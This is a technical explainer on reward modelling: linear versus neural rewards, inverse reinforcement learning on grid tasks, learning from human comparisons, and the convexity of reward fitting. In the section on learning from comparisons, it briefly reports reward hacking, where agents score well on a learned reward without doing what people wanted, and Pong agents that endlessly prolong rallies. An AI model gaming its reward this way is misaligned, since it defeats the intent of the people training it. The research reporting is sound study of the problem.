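A linear reward also can't make the effect of one variable depend on another. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests its methods on Objectworld, a grid of coloured objects where the reward has this kind of dependence. A cell is good if it lies within 3 steps of an object of the first colour and within 2 steps of one of the second, bad if it meets only the first condition, and neutral otherwise. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the first and second conditions hold and 0 when they don't, and let good cells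 be worth +1 and bad cells −1. The reward is then $2ab - a$. Meeting condition $b$ adds 2 when $a$ holds and nothing when it doesn't, whereas a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ has to add the same amount in both cases. Even if a designer has already turned the inputs into these yes/no tests, someone must also supply the product $ab$ for a linear reward to fit.

### Counting blue cells

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also introduces a harder test, Binaryworld, in which every cell of a grid is randomly blue or red. The input for a cell is the list of nine colours in the 3×3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The paper gives only the signs, so we use +1 and −1 here.

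How close can a weighted sum of the nine colours come? Code blue as 1 and red as 0, and let $n$ be the number of blue cells. If the colours are independent and equally likely, 126 of the 512 possible patterns have four blue cells and another 126 have five. The mean reward is zero and its variance is $252/512 \approx 0.49$. The nine cells play identical roles, so the least-squares fit gives them equal weights, and the problem reduces to a regression on $n$, whose variance is $9/4$:

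$$\text{slope} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n, r)}{\operatorname{Var}(n)} = \frac{(4 - 5)\cdot 126/512}{9/4} \approx -0.109, \qquad R^2 = \frac{(-0.109)^2 \cdot 9/4}{252/512} \approx 0.055$$

Each additional blue cell lowers the fitted reward by about 0.11, and the fit explains about 5.5% of the variance.

| Blue cells | True reward | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.16 |
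| 4 | +1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.49 |

The fit correctly ranks four blue cells above five, but it shrinks the gap from 2 to 0.11. It ranks an all-red block highest, although the true reward there is zero. An agent that followed it would look for red areas and pass over the cells that give reward. Fitting to comparisons between random cells would change the size of the slope but not its sign, so the ranking would be the same.

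A linear reward can't represent the true rule even if the nine cells have different weights. For any choice of weights, the average reward over all patterns with $n$ blue cells is $\frac{n}{9}\sum_i w_i$ plus a constant, because each cell is blue in a fraction $n/9$ of those patterns. This average is a straight line in $n$, so it can't be higher at four than at both three and five, as the true rule requires. The same contradiction arose in the car example, with speed in place of the number of blue cells.

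Two hand-designed features represent the rule exactly. One equals 1 when the count is four and has weight +1, and the other equals 1 when the count is five and has weight −1. But the designer has to know a lot to write them. Someone who knew that the count matters and supplied only $n$ would gain nothing, since $n$ is already a weighted sum of the nine inputs. Products of pairs of cells wouldn't help either. Swapping every colour changes the sign of the reward but not whether two cells match, so the two are uncorrelated across all patterns and the 5.5% doesn't change. The same paper reports that a neural network can learn the rule from the nine colours without being told about counts.

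### Forms that look similar

Several rewards that people call linear do not have these limits, because their inputs are not the raw variables. The extreme case is the reward table, which has one yes/no feature per state. In an appendix, Knox and colleagues point out that if states and actions are discrete, one such feature for each combination of state, action and next state makes every deterministic reward linear. For Binaryworld, this means 512 weights, one for each pattern, and the rule fits perfectly. But training on 125 of the 126 four-blue patterns teaches the model nothing about the last. Knox and colleagues note that such a model typically needs more training data in complex tasks, and that it can't carry what it learned to a new task in which, say, the same type of object has the same reward. The nine-weight model does generalise from every pattern to every other one, but it does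 so incorrectly.

Quadratic costs are the standard choice in control engineering. A controller that should hold the state near a target $s^*$ receives the reward

$$r(s) = -(s - s^*)^\top Q\,(s - s^*)$$

where the matrix $Q$ sets how much each deviation, and each pair of deviations together, costs. Multiplying this out gives a sum of squares, products and single variables, each with its own coefficient. The reward is therefore linear in those terms and can be fitted in the same convex way, but it isn't linear in $s$. The car reward built from $s$ and $s^2$ is the one-variable case. The name "linear-quadratic" control can mislead here, because "linear" describes how the system moves and "quadratic" describes the cost. The extra terms add up quickly: 96 variables have 96 squares and 4,560 pairwise products, so the full quadratic form has 4,752 weights. Binaryworld shows that even these may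 not suffice.

One of the comparison methods of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also adds up the raw observed variables along a trajectory, then passes the totals to a neural network. It can favour a moderate average speed, but it still gives steady and alternating driving the same score. Because it scores only whole trajectories, it can rank them but can't serve as a reward for single steps. A linear layer on a language model's embedding takes inputs that training has already shaped, so it isn't linear in raw variables.

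### Coordinates

Whether a reward is linear depends on which variables describe the state. Suppose a robot should go to a charging point in the middle of a room. If its state is the position $(x, y)$, a linear reward can only favour one direction, and the robot ends up against a wall. If its state is instead its distance $d$ and bearing $\theta$ from the charger, the reward $-d$ is linear and needs a single weight. But this change of variables can make other rewards nonlinear. A reward for staying as far east as possible is linear in $x$, but with the charger as origin, $x = d\cos\theta$, which is not linear in $d$ and $\theta$.

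Changes of unit, shifts of the origin and rotations of the axes make no such difference. If the new variables are $s' = As + b$ with $A$ invertible, then $w \cdot s' = (A^\top w)\cdot s + w \cdot b$, which is linear in the old variables plus a constant. Only nonlinear changes alter what the form can express, and they can be easy to overlook. A heading stored in degrees from 0 to 360 is a poor input, because 1° and 359° are almost the same direction but get nearly the most different rewards. If the simulator stores the cosine and sine of the heading instead,

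$$w_1\cos\theta + w_2\sin\theta = A\cos(\theta - \theta_0)$$

where the two weights set the height $A$ and the preferred heading $\theta_0$. A linear reward can now favour any heading, because the possible states lie on a circle and every point of a circle is at its edge.

The curvature can also come from the car's physics. If the car's state includes its fuel use $f$, and $f = s^2$, then $r = 2s - f$ is linear in two raw variables and peaks at speed 1, as the person wanted. But in a car whose engine uses half the fuel, the same weights make the reward peak at speed 2, though the person may not have cared about fuel at all.

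So whoever wrote the simulator has often done some of the feature design already. Bıyık and colleagues note that a linear reward could have handled mini-golf if given more inputs, such as the distance to each target, while a nonlinear one needed only speed and angle. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) similarly found that, when learning from demonstrations, a Gaussian-process reward could work with much less expressive features than a linear one.

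### Where constant slopes are enough

A reward that is linear in raw state variables is adequate when people want as much or as little as possible of each variable, and the trade-offs between variables are constant. Forward speed in a simulated walking task is the usual example. Even with such a simple reward, the behaviour can be complex, since the agent must learn to coordinate its joints to go fast.

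The true rewards in the experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show how often this condition holds in more realistic tasks. In traffic control, one of the two rewards is the mean speed of all vehicles, which is linear in the speeds with the same weight on each. The other rewards closeness to a target speed and penalises short gaps relative to speed, and neither part is linear. One of the pandemic rewards mixes the cases:

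$$r = -10\,C_t - 0.1\left(\frac{s_t}{4}\right)^{1.5} - 0.02\,|s_t - s_{t-1}|$$

where $C_t$ is the share of people in critical condition and $s_t$ is the regulation stage, from 0 to 4. The first term is exactly linear. The second bends only slightly, and a straight line through its end points is never off by more than about 0.015. The third is the problem, because it penalises changes in both directions, whereas a weighted sum of the old and new stages that penalises tightening must reward loosening by the same amount.

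A linear reward on blood glucose is dangerous for insulin dosing. One true reward in this setting penalises a squared measure of risk that is lowest at about 139 mg/dL. A linear reward always favours either higher or lower glucose, and either extreme can kill the patient. It may still rank recorded trajectories fairly well if most of them err on the same side. For example, if glucose is too high in most of them, lower values are better over that range. The error appears when an agent optimises the reward and pushes glucose past the best value.

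When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the designed features with the environment's raw variables, scores fell on both the insulin and pandemic tasks. On the pandemic task, the designed features had scored 0.73 and 0.94, and the 312 raw variables did substantially worse. Most of the pandemic reward above is close to linear, so this drop is probably due more to irrelevant variables affecting the choice of questions than to the limits of a linear model.

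## Neural reward models

A neural network can fit both answers about the car without anyone having to guess a formula for moderate speed. A small network with one hidden layer computes

$$f_\theta(s) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; u_j s + b_j)$$

Each term contains a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero while its weighted input is negative and rises in a straight line once the input is positive. Training adjusts $v_j$, $u_j$ and $b_j$ together, so it sets where each unit switches on as well as how much the unit counts. Two units are enough for the car. If the person again prefers speed 1.0 in 80% of the comparisons, one solution is

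$$r(s) = -2.77\max(0,\; s-1) - 2.77\max(0,\; 1-s)$$

This reward peaks at speed 1 and falls linearly on either side. At speeds 0.5 and 1.5 it is $2.77 \times 0.5 \approx \ln 4$ below the peak, which matches the observed 80%.

The likelihoods for comparisons and demonstrations don't change when a network replaces the weighted sum. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss has two factors for each state:

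$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_s \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(s)}\; \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s)$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial r(s)$ measures how the loss changes as the reward in state $s$ increases, and it doesn't depend on how the model computes that reward. The factor $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s)$ comes from backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how each weight in a network affects its output. For a linear reward, this factor is $\varphi(s)$, which gives the same updates as before. For a network, it depends on the current weights, so the loss is no longer convex.

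### Speeds nobody asked about

Above speed 1.5, the tent keeps falling in a straight line, to −2.77 at speed 2 and −5.5 at speed 3. The quadratic feature with weight 5.5 fits the same answers but gives −5.5 and −22 at those speeds. The tent model predicts that the person would pick speed 1 over speed 2 in 94% of cases, while the quadratic model predicts 99.6%, and the data don't support either prediction over the other.

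Even the direction of the slope above speed 1.5 can be arbitrary. A third unit, $\max(0,\, s-1.5)$, with output weight $v_3$, outputs zero at speeds 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so every value of $v_3$ fits the answers equally well. With $v_3 = 0$, the reward is still the tent. With $v_3 = 5.55$, the reward starts rising at 1.5, returns to its peak value at speed 2 and is 2.77 above that peak at speed 3, so an agent that maximises this reward drives as fast as the car can go.

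More answers about the same three speeds won't help determine $v_3$. Its gradient is proportional to the unit's output, which is zero on all the data, so $v_3$ keeps the random value it had when training began. A penalty on large weights would shrink it to zero, but that would reflect the designer's preference for small weights rather than the person's preference about speed. Only a question about a speed above 1.5 would provide evidence for setting $v_3$.

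The straight line comes from the choice of ReLUs. Each unit adds at most one bend to this network's reward, so the slope is constant beyond the last bend. Far from the data, a ReLU network therefore behaves like a reward that is linear in the raw variable. With units that level off, such as the hyperbolic tangent, the reward would flatten out instead.

### Learning from demonstrations

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* puts a network inside the maximum-entropy likelihood. Each update has five steps:

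1. The network computes the reward of every state.
2. A planning algorithm finds the policy for that reward. It repeats $Q(s,a) = r(s) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ and $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ until the values settle, and then sets $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$.
3. The program follows this policy forwards from the start and adds up how often it expects to visit each state.
4. It subtracts these expected visits from the expert's visits.
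5. Backpropagation passes the difference through the network and adjusts the weights.

If the expert crosses a bridge in nine out of ten demonstrations and the current policy would cross it in four, the difference is 0.5 visits per demonstration, and the update raises the bridge's reward. The update also changes the reward of other states with similar inputs, because all states share the same weights.

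The gradient is exact, but it takes a lot of computation because the program must solve a planning problem at every update. The program must also know the transition probabilities.

### Objectworld and Binaryworld

The same paper tested the method on the two grid tasks on which the raw linear form failed. The Objectworld map had 32×32 cells. The inputs for each cell were either its distances to the nearest object of each colour or a list of yes/no tests on those distances. The demonstrations came from the optimal policy for the true reward, except that 30% of the actions were random. The network had two hidden layers of ReLUs.

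The paper scored each learned reward by expected value difference. This is the highest possible expected return under the true reward minus the expected return, also under the true reward, of the best policy for the learned reward, so zero is a perfect score. The paper also tested each learned reward on transfer maps, which were new random maps without demonstrations, to see whether the model had learned the rule or just the original map.

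Its main competitor was a Gaussian-process method from Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. This method keeps a set of support points $x_i$, which are feature vectors with estimated rewards, and computes the reward of any other state from its similarity to them:

$$r(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad k(x, x') = e^{-\frac{\xi}{2}\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}$$

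The coefficients $\alpha_i$ are computed from the estimated rewards, and $\xi$ controls how quickly similarity decreases with distance. The predicted reward returns to zero far from every support point, which is again due to the model rather than the data.

On Objectworld, linear maximum-entropy IRL captured the reward poorly, while the Gaussian process and the network both came much closer. The Gaussian process produced a good model from few demonstrations, but the network needed more demonstrations to reach the same level with either kind of input. The Gaussian process's assumption that similar states have similar rewards suits Objectworld, where states with the same reward form clusters in the space of distances.

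The assumption that similar patterns have similar rewards fails in Binaryworld, where the reward depends on whether exactly four or five of nine cells are blue. With blue coded as 1 and red as 0, the squared distance between two patterns is the number of cells in which they differ. Turning one red cell blue can change the reward from +1 to −1, yet two patterns with four blue cells each can differ in eight cells and both have a reward of +1. With $\xi = 1$, the similarity is 0.61 for the pair with opposite rewards and 0.02 for the pair with equal rewards. The Gaussian process gave correct rewards for some patterns in the demonstrations but inaccurate rewards for patterns outside them. It needed many more demonstrations to cover the 512 patterns.

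The network learned the rule accurately and also did better on the transfer maps. The rule is in fact easy for a ReLU network to express. If $n$ is the number of blue cells, which is a plain sum of the nine inputs, then four hidden units reproduce the reward exactly (with values of +1 and −1):

$$r = \max(0, n-3) - 3\max(0, n-4) + 3\max(0, n-5) - \max(0, n-6)$$

This is 1 at $n = 4$, $2 - 3 = -1$ at $n = 5$, and 0 at every other count. Another nonlinear method, which builds features by joining yes/no tests with "and", did poorly because, according to the paper, it would need a separate combination for each of the 512 patterns.

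A further experiment removed the distances and neighbourhood lists, so the input for each cell recorded only what was in that cell. A five-layer convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring cells, had to learn the spatial features itself. This took more demonstrations, but with enough of them the results approached those obtained with the supplied features. They could not have been better than those results, because the experimenters had calculated the true reward from the supplied features. Nobody can supply ideal features in a real task, so the comparison probably understates the value of learning them.

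### Later results on the same tasks

These were early experiments on toy problems, and later work has qualified their results. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) stacked one Gaussian process on another, so that the upper one learns new features and the lower one computes the reward from them. The stacked and ordinary versions both performed satisfactorily on the Binaryworld training maps, but the stacked version was much better on transfer maps. Patterns with the same reward were mixed together in the original inputs but formed clusters in the stacked version's learned feature space. Learning features therefore seems to matter more on this task than whether the model is a neural network, though Jin and colleagues did not include a network in their comparison.

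*CWAE-IRL* (2019) reports that deep maximum-entropy IRL overestimated the reward in several places on a 10×10 Objectworld. This evidence is weak because it comes from comparing reward maps on a small grid, and an overestimate matters only if it changes the best policy.

*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a more serious challenge. Its reward is $-\tfrac{1}{2}d^2$, where $d$ is the distance in a curved space between a state's features and a learned point. This reward is nonlinear but has only one parameter per feature. On 32×32 Objectworld maps with 50 objects, both curved versions beat the neural network and the linear model, on the training maps and on four transfer maps. The gap may depend partly on tuning, because the experimenters tried several curvatures and the most strongly curved version did best.

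The experimenters also fitted the models to recordings of visitors in a museum gallery with 13 exhibits. The curved reward had 15 parameters and the network had 1,601, but only 18 recorded walks were available for training. The curved reward predicted the four test walks best. The experimenters then varied the distances to two exhibits and checked whether the effect of one distance depended on the other. They found no such interaction in the network's reward, although a network can represent one. With so few training walks, the network's extra flexibility may have gone unused.

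### Robots with unknown dynamics

Deep maximum-entropy IRL can't be applied directly to a real robot arm, because its states are continuous and nobody has an exact model of how it moves. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with samples. They learn a cost, which is a reward with the opposite sign. In terms of returns, their gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \log P \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta G_\theta(\tau_i) - \sum_{j=1}^{M} \omega_j \nabla_\theta G_\theta(\tau_j), \qquad \omega_j \propto \frac{e^{G_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

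The $\tau_i$ are the demonstrations, the $\tau_j$ are sampled trajectories, and the weights $\omega_j$ add up to one. Dividing by $q(\tau_j)$, the probability density of sampling that trajectory, stops common samples from counting too much.

Earlier sampling methods drew all their trajectories from a fixed distribution. If the network wrongly assigned a high reward to a state that these samples never reached, nothing would lower that reward. Finn and colleagues instead sample from a policy that they improve a little after each update of the reward network. The policy moves towards states to which the network currently assigns high rewards, so its samples expose mistakes there, and the next update corrects them. In simulated navigation, reaching and peg insertion, extra samples generally did not help the earlier methods.

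The networks in these simulations had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters, and the experiments provided only a few dozen demonstrations. Finn and colleagues therefore added two penalties. The first discourages abrupt changes in the cost from one moment to the next, and the second encourages the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration. Without the first penalty, the simulated robot never got the peg into the hole.

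People guided the arm of a real PR2 robot through two tasks. With the learned cost, the robot placed a dish in a rack successfully every time, whereas the researchers' hand-written cost made it move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another, and the score was the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup.

| Method for the pouring task | Score |
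|---|---|
| Neural cost, guided cost learning | 84.7% |
| Neural cost, earlier sampling method | 10% |
| Simpler cost, guided cost learning | 0% |

The simpler cost, which Finn and colleagues call affine, is $\lVert Ax + b\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on motor effort. It is therefore quadratic in the raw inputs $x$ and more flexible than a raw linear reward. It probably failed because its cost at the midpoint between two states can't exceed the average of their costs. The robot should start with the cup upright and end with it tilted over the target. Roughly halfway between, the cup is half tilted above the table and the almonds spill, but this function can't give that state a higher cost than both the start and end states.

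The earlier sampling method scored 10%, so a flexible cost alone wasn't enough. The successful cost also didn't generalise well. When Finn and colleagues used the learned pouring cost to train a new policy from scratch, it scored 34%, compared with 84.7% for the policy that had learned alongside the cost. Their attempt to learn a cost directly from camera pixels failed because too many costs fitted the demonstrations, so they used visual features from a separately trained network.

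### Learning from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained their networks with the Bradley–Terry loss on the summed rewards of short clips. Under the basic formula, each comparison pushes the reward up by the same amount at every step of the chosen clip and down by that amount at every step of the rejected one, regardless of which moment decided the choice. The network can learn which moments matter only from many comparisons, for example if hits on enemy ships keep appearing in the chosen clips.

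The agent practises on the current predicted reward while people compare clips of its recent behaviour and the network trains on their answers. For simulated robots, the network had two hidden layers of 64 units each. For Atari games, it passed four successive video frames, with the score blacked out, through four convolutional layers.

Christiano and colleagues trained three such networks, each on a different random resample of the answers, and averaged their normalised predictions. They also used disagreement among the networks to choose which clips to show. In the car example, three networks with different random values of $v_3$ would disagree about speed 2, which would prompt a question about it. This measure of uncertainty was crude, and on some tasks choosing questions at random worked better.

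With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent beat one trained with the same reinforcement-learning method on the game's own score, since people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

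The robot results are weaker evidence for neural rewards than they seem. Christiano and colleagues note that the true rewards in those tasks are all second-degree polynomials of the inputs, so a simpler model could have learned them. They chose a network so that the same method would work for behaviours whose reward has no known formula. For example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

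When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the learned rewards became unreliable as the agent improved and reached situations that the early clips had not covered. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons during training lets people correct the reward in the situations the agent now reaches, much as guided cost learning corrects its cost function with samples that it updates during training.

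In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations on nine games. Without access to the game's score, their agents beat an imitation-learning baseline on seven games and played better than humans on two. They still found cases of reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the learned reward without doing what people wanted.

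Researchers later developed methods to learn more from each answer. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe one that recalculates the rewards of the agent's past experience whenever the network changes, and another that uses the network's confident predictions to label unanswered comparisons. In a benchmark with simulated raters, however, both the original method and the one that recalculates past rewards performed well only when the raters made no errors, and their performance fell sharply as the answers became more random.

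### Starting from a pretrained network

All the reward networks so far learned from scratch, apart from the visual features in the pouring task. Recent robot systems can start from vision-language models, which are large networks already trained on images and text. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, use one to build a reward that takes a written criterion as an extra input:

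$$r(\tau, l) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} g_\theta(o_{1:i},\, l)$$

Here $l$ is a phrase such as "speed" or "carefulness", and $o_{1:i}$ is everything the robot's cameras have recorded up to step $i$. A person compares two complete attempts on each criterion separately, and each answer adds its own Bradley–Terry term to the training loss. The pretrained network can already relate phrases such as "fast" and "efficient", so annotators don't have to agree on a fixed list of criteria or wording.

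Because $g_\theta$ takes the whole history as input, its output can also depend on the order of events. A reward that sums separate scores for single states can't do this unless the state records enough about the past.

Torne and colleagues train a policy to imitate recorded behaviour given its scores on all the criteria, and then give it high scores as targets, rather than combining the criteria into one reward to maximise. Since the network's outputs have no upper limit, an arbitrary high target could lie far outside the scores of the recorded behaviour. They therefore standardise the scores on each criterion to make sensible targets easier to choose.

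This approach beat methods with sparse rewards or a single overall preference by 38 percentage points across four real and two simulated tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table. The gain can't be credited to the pretrained network alone, because the approach also collects more detailed feedback and trains its policy on several scores at once.

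## Why linear rewards train reliably and networks can get stuck

Fitting a reward model usually means starting from arbitrary parameters and moving them downhill on the loss. For a linear reward, this procedure can't get trapped at a poor answer, because the loss for comparisons is convex. To prove this, let $x_j$ be the feature totals of the chosen clip minus those of the rejected clip in answer $j$, and let $p_j = \sigma(w \cdot x_j)$ be the model's probability for that answer. Then

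$$L(w) = \sum_j \log\big(1 + e^{-w \cdot x_j}\big), \qquad \nabla L = -\sum_j (1-p_j)\,x_j, \qquad H = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,x_j x_j^\top$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The curvature of the loss along any direction $u$ is

$$u^\top H u = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,(u \cdot x_j)^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so the loss never curves downwards for any weights and data. A tie only adds a term linear in $w$, which has no curvature.

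The proof depends on both the linear reward and the noise model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which makes the probability of an answer $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(w \cdot x)$. The loss for one answer then lies between about 0.05 and 3.0. A curve that stays between two limits over the whole line can't be convex unless it is flat, so even a linear reward loses the guarantee under this noise model.

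For demonstrations, the maximum-entropy loss is $\log Z(w) - w \cdot F(\tau)$. The term $w \cdot F(\tau)$ is linear in $w$, so all the curvature comes from $\log Z$. Differentiating $\log Z$ twice gives the covariance matrix of the feature totals under the current model:

$$u^\top H u = \operatorname{Var}_{\tau' \sim P}\big(u \cdot F(\tau')\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

When transitions are random, the maximum causal entropy version needs a different argument. Its expected log-likelihood is the expert's return minus the best value that any policy could reach if it also earned a bonus for entropy:

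$$w \cdot \mu(\pi_E) - \max_\pi\big[w \cdot \mu(\pi) + \mathcal{H}(\pi)\big]$$

For each policy, the bracket is linear in $w$ plus a constant. The maximum of many such functions can only bend upwards, so the log-likelihood bends downwards and its negative is a convex loss. Gleave and Toyer reach the same result by showing that maximising the likelihood of a linear reward is equivalent to minimising the dual function of the entropy problem. Such dual functions are always convex.

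Both arguments assume that the program computes the gradient exactly. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that an exact algorithm learned better rewards than approximate ones.

### What convexity leaves open

A convex loss may have no lowest point. If some weight vector agrees with every answer, the weights grow without limit during training, as in the car example, so their final size depends on when training stops. Adding a penalty such as $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ gives the loss a single, finite minimum.

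The loss can also be flat. If $u \cdot x_j = 0$ for every answer, as happens with redundant features, moving the weights along $u$ doesn't change the loss. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) add a penalty for this reason when they fit a Bradley–Terry model to trajectory features. Their error bound includes a separate term for the bias the penalty introduces. If the data determine only that two weights add up to 5, a small penalty will set each to about 2.5, even though the data contain no evidence for an equal split.

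Finally, convexity applies only to fitting the reward. An agent with a neural policy can still fail to learn to overtake, even if the reward's weights on speed and collisions are exactly right.

### Two small networks that break convexity

The reward $r(x) = a\,b\,x$ multiplies its input by two weights in turn, like a network with one hidden unit and no ReLU. It can express exactly the same rewards as $r(x) = wx$. Suppose a person prefers a clip whose $x$ is higher by 1, so that the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-ab})$. Its derivatives are

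$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -\big(1-\sigma(ab)\big)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -\big(1-\sigma(ab)\big)\,a, \qquad H(0,0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the origin the gradient is zero and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The curvature there is $-\tfrac12$ along the line $a = b$ and $+\tfrac12$ along the line $a = -b$, so the origin is a saddle. The loss is not convex, because it is 0.31 at both $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but higher at the origin, which is halfway between them.

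Gradient descent with small steps ends at the saddle only if it starts exactly on the line $a = -b$, but starting near the saddle still slows training. From $a = b = 0.01$, with steps of size 0.1, it takes about 80 steps to reach a reward difference of 0.25. The linear model gets there in six steps from $w = 0$. The two models can express the same rewards, so the delay comes entirely from how the parameters enter the formula.

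Worse, a ReLU can stop training entirely. Let $r(x) = \max(0, wx)$, and suppose the person prefers $x = 2$ to $x = 1$. With any negative $w$, both rewards are zero, so the model predicts 50% and the loss is $\ln 2$. A small change in $w$ leaves both rewards at zero, so the gradient is zero and training never changes $w$. Any positive $w$ would give a lower loss. The model is stuck at a poor local optimum, where small changes to $w$ don't reduce the loss even though much better values exist.

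The linear reward $r(x) = wx$ does not get stuck when training starts at the same point, $w = -1$. Its loss there is 1.31, higher than the ReLU's 0.69, but its gradient is $-0.73$, so gradient descent raises $w$ until it is positive and the model ranks the two inputs correctly.

If the starting weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all runs with this single unit fail. With ten such units added together, training fails only if all ten start with negative weights, which happens once in 1,024 runs. Real networks also have biases and inputs of both signs, so it is rare for every unit to be inactive on all the data.

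### Planning inside the loss

Comparisons give the program a fixed set of clips and answers, so each gradient needs only a pass through the network in each direction. With demonstrations, the gradient also depends on how an agent would behave under the current reward, and every change to the reward changes that behaviour. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

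$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

The outer problem looks for the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable. The inner problem finds the policy for that reward, and the entropy term $\mathcal{H}$ ensures that there is only one best policy. Instead of solving the inner problem before every reward update, as deep maximum-entropy IRL does, Zeng and colleagues alternate single steps:

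1. Evaluate the current policy under the current reward, which gives the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action.
2. Improve the policy once by making each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$.
3. Take one expert trajectory and sample one from the new policy.
4. Move $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expert's return relative to the sampled one.

The policy can lag behind the reward, so that step 4 compares the expert with behaviour that the current reward wouldn't produce. In Zeng and colleagues' analysis, each policy step multiplies the existing error in $Q$ by at most $\gamma$, and each reward update adds an error proportional to the size of the update. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the accumulated error can reach 100 times what a single update adds. They therefore make the reward steps small enough for the policy to keep up.

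Their guarantee for general rewards is that the squared gradient falls below $\epsilon$, on average, within $O(\epsilon^{-2})$ steps, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many steps. The algorithm therefore finds an approximately stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero. Such a point need not be optimal for a network, as the saddle and the inactive ReLU unit show. For a linear reward the likelihood is concave, so every stationary point is a global optimum.

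The general guarantee also requires the gradient of the reward with respect to its parameters to be bounded and to change smoothly. A linear reward with bounded features meets both conditions, but a ReLU network doesn't, because its gradient jumps when a unit switches on.

In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) extend the method to cases where the learner can't experiment, as in medicine. The program learns a model of the environment from recorded transitions and penalises actions whose predicted effects are uncertain. The likelihood then splits into a tractable surrogate and an error term, which is small if the model is accurate in the states the expert visits. They prove that, for linear rewards, every stationary point of the surrogate is a global optimum.

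They remark that the surrogate isn't concave even for a linear reward, but that seems too cautious. The surrogate is the expert's return minus the maximum over policies of functions linear in $\theta$, and the uncertainty penalty doesn't depend on $\theta$. The argument for maximum causal entropy therefore applies here too. The full likelihood can fail to be concave, because its error term adds and subtracts values under the learned and the true dynamics.

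### Global optimality for very wide networks

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, go beyond stationary points for one kind of neural reward:

$$r_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j \max(0,\; \theta_j \cdot x)$$

Here $m$ is the width of the network, $x$ describes a state and an action, and training changes only the $\theta_j$. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear in these weights as long as no unit switches on or off. If none switches during training, the reward is a weighted sum $\Psi(x) \cdot \theta$, whose features $\Psi$ come from the random starting weights. In a very wide network, small changes to each unit's weights can add up to a large change in the reward, so few units switch.

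For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues show that the objective is concave in $\theta$ up to an error of order $m^{-1/2}$. They conclude that every stationary point is a global optimum in the limit of infinite width. Their algorithm updates the value network once for each reward update and needs $O(\epsilon^{-8})$ steps, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 256. A second version runs an inner loop and needs only $O(\epsilon^{-4})$ reward updates, but the loop gets one step longer each time, so the inner steps again total $O(\epsilon^{-8})$. These are upper bounds, and real training may be much faster.

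Three of the assumptions limit what the result means for practice:

- **The output weights $b_j$ stay fixed at random values of +1 or −1.** In the example $r = abx$, fixing $b$ at 1 or −1 leaves a linear model and removes the saddle. Ordinary training adjusts both layers, so the saddles can return.
- **The input map is given.** Someone must supply a vector $x$ of length 1 that is different for every combination of state and action. The theorem doesn't explain how to obtain a useful representation from camera images.
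- **Training stays close to the starting point.** The reward then behaves like a linear model with random features. This makes the optimisation tractable, but it gives up the learning of new features, which is the main reason to use a network instead of a linear reward.

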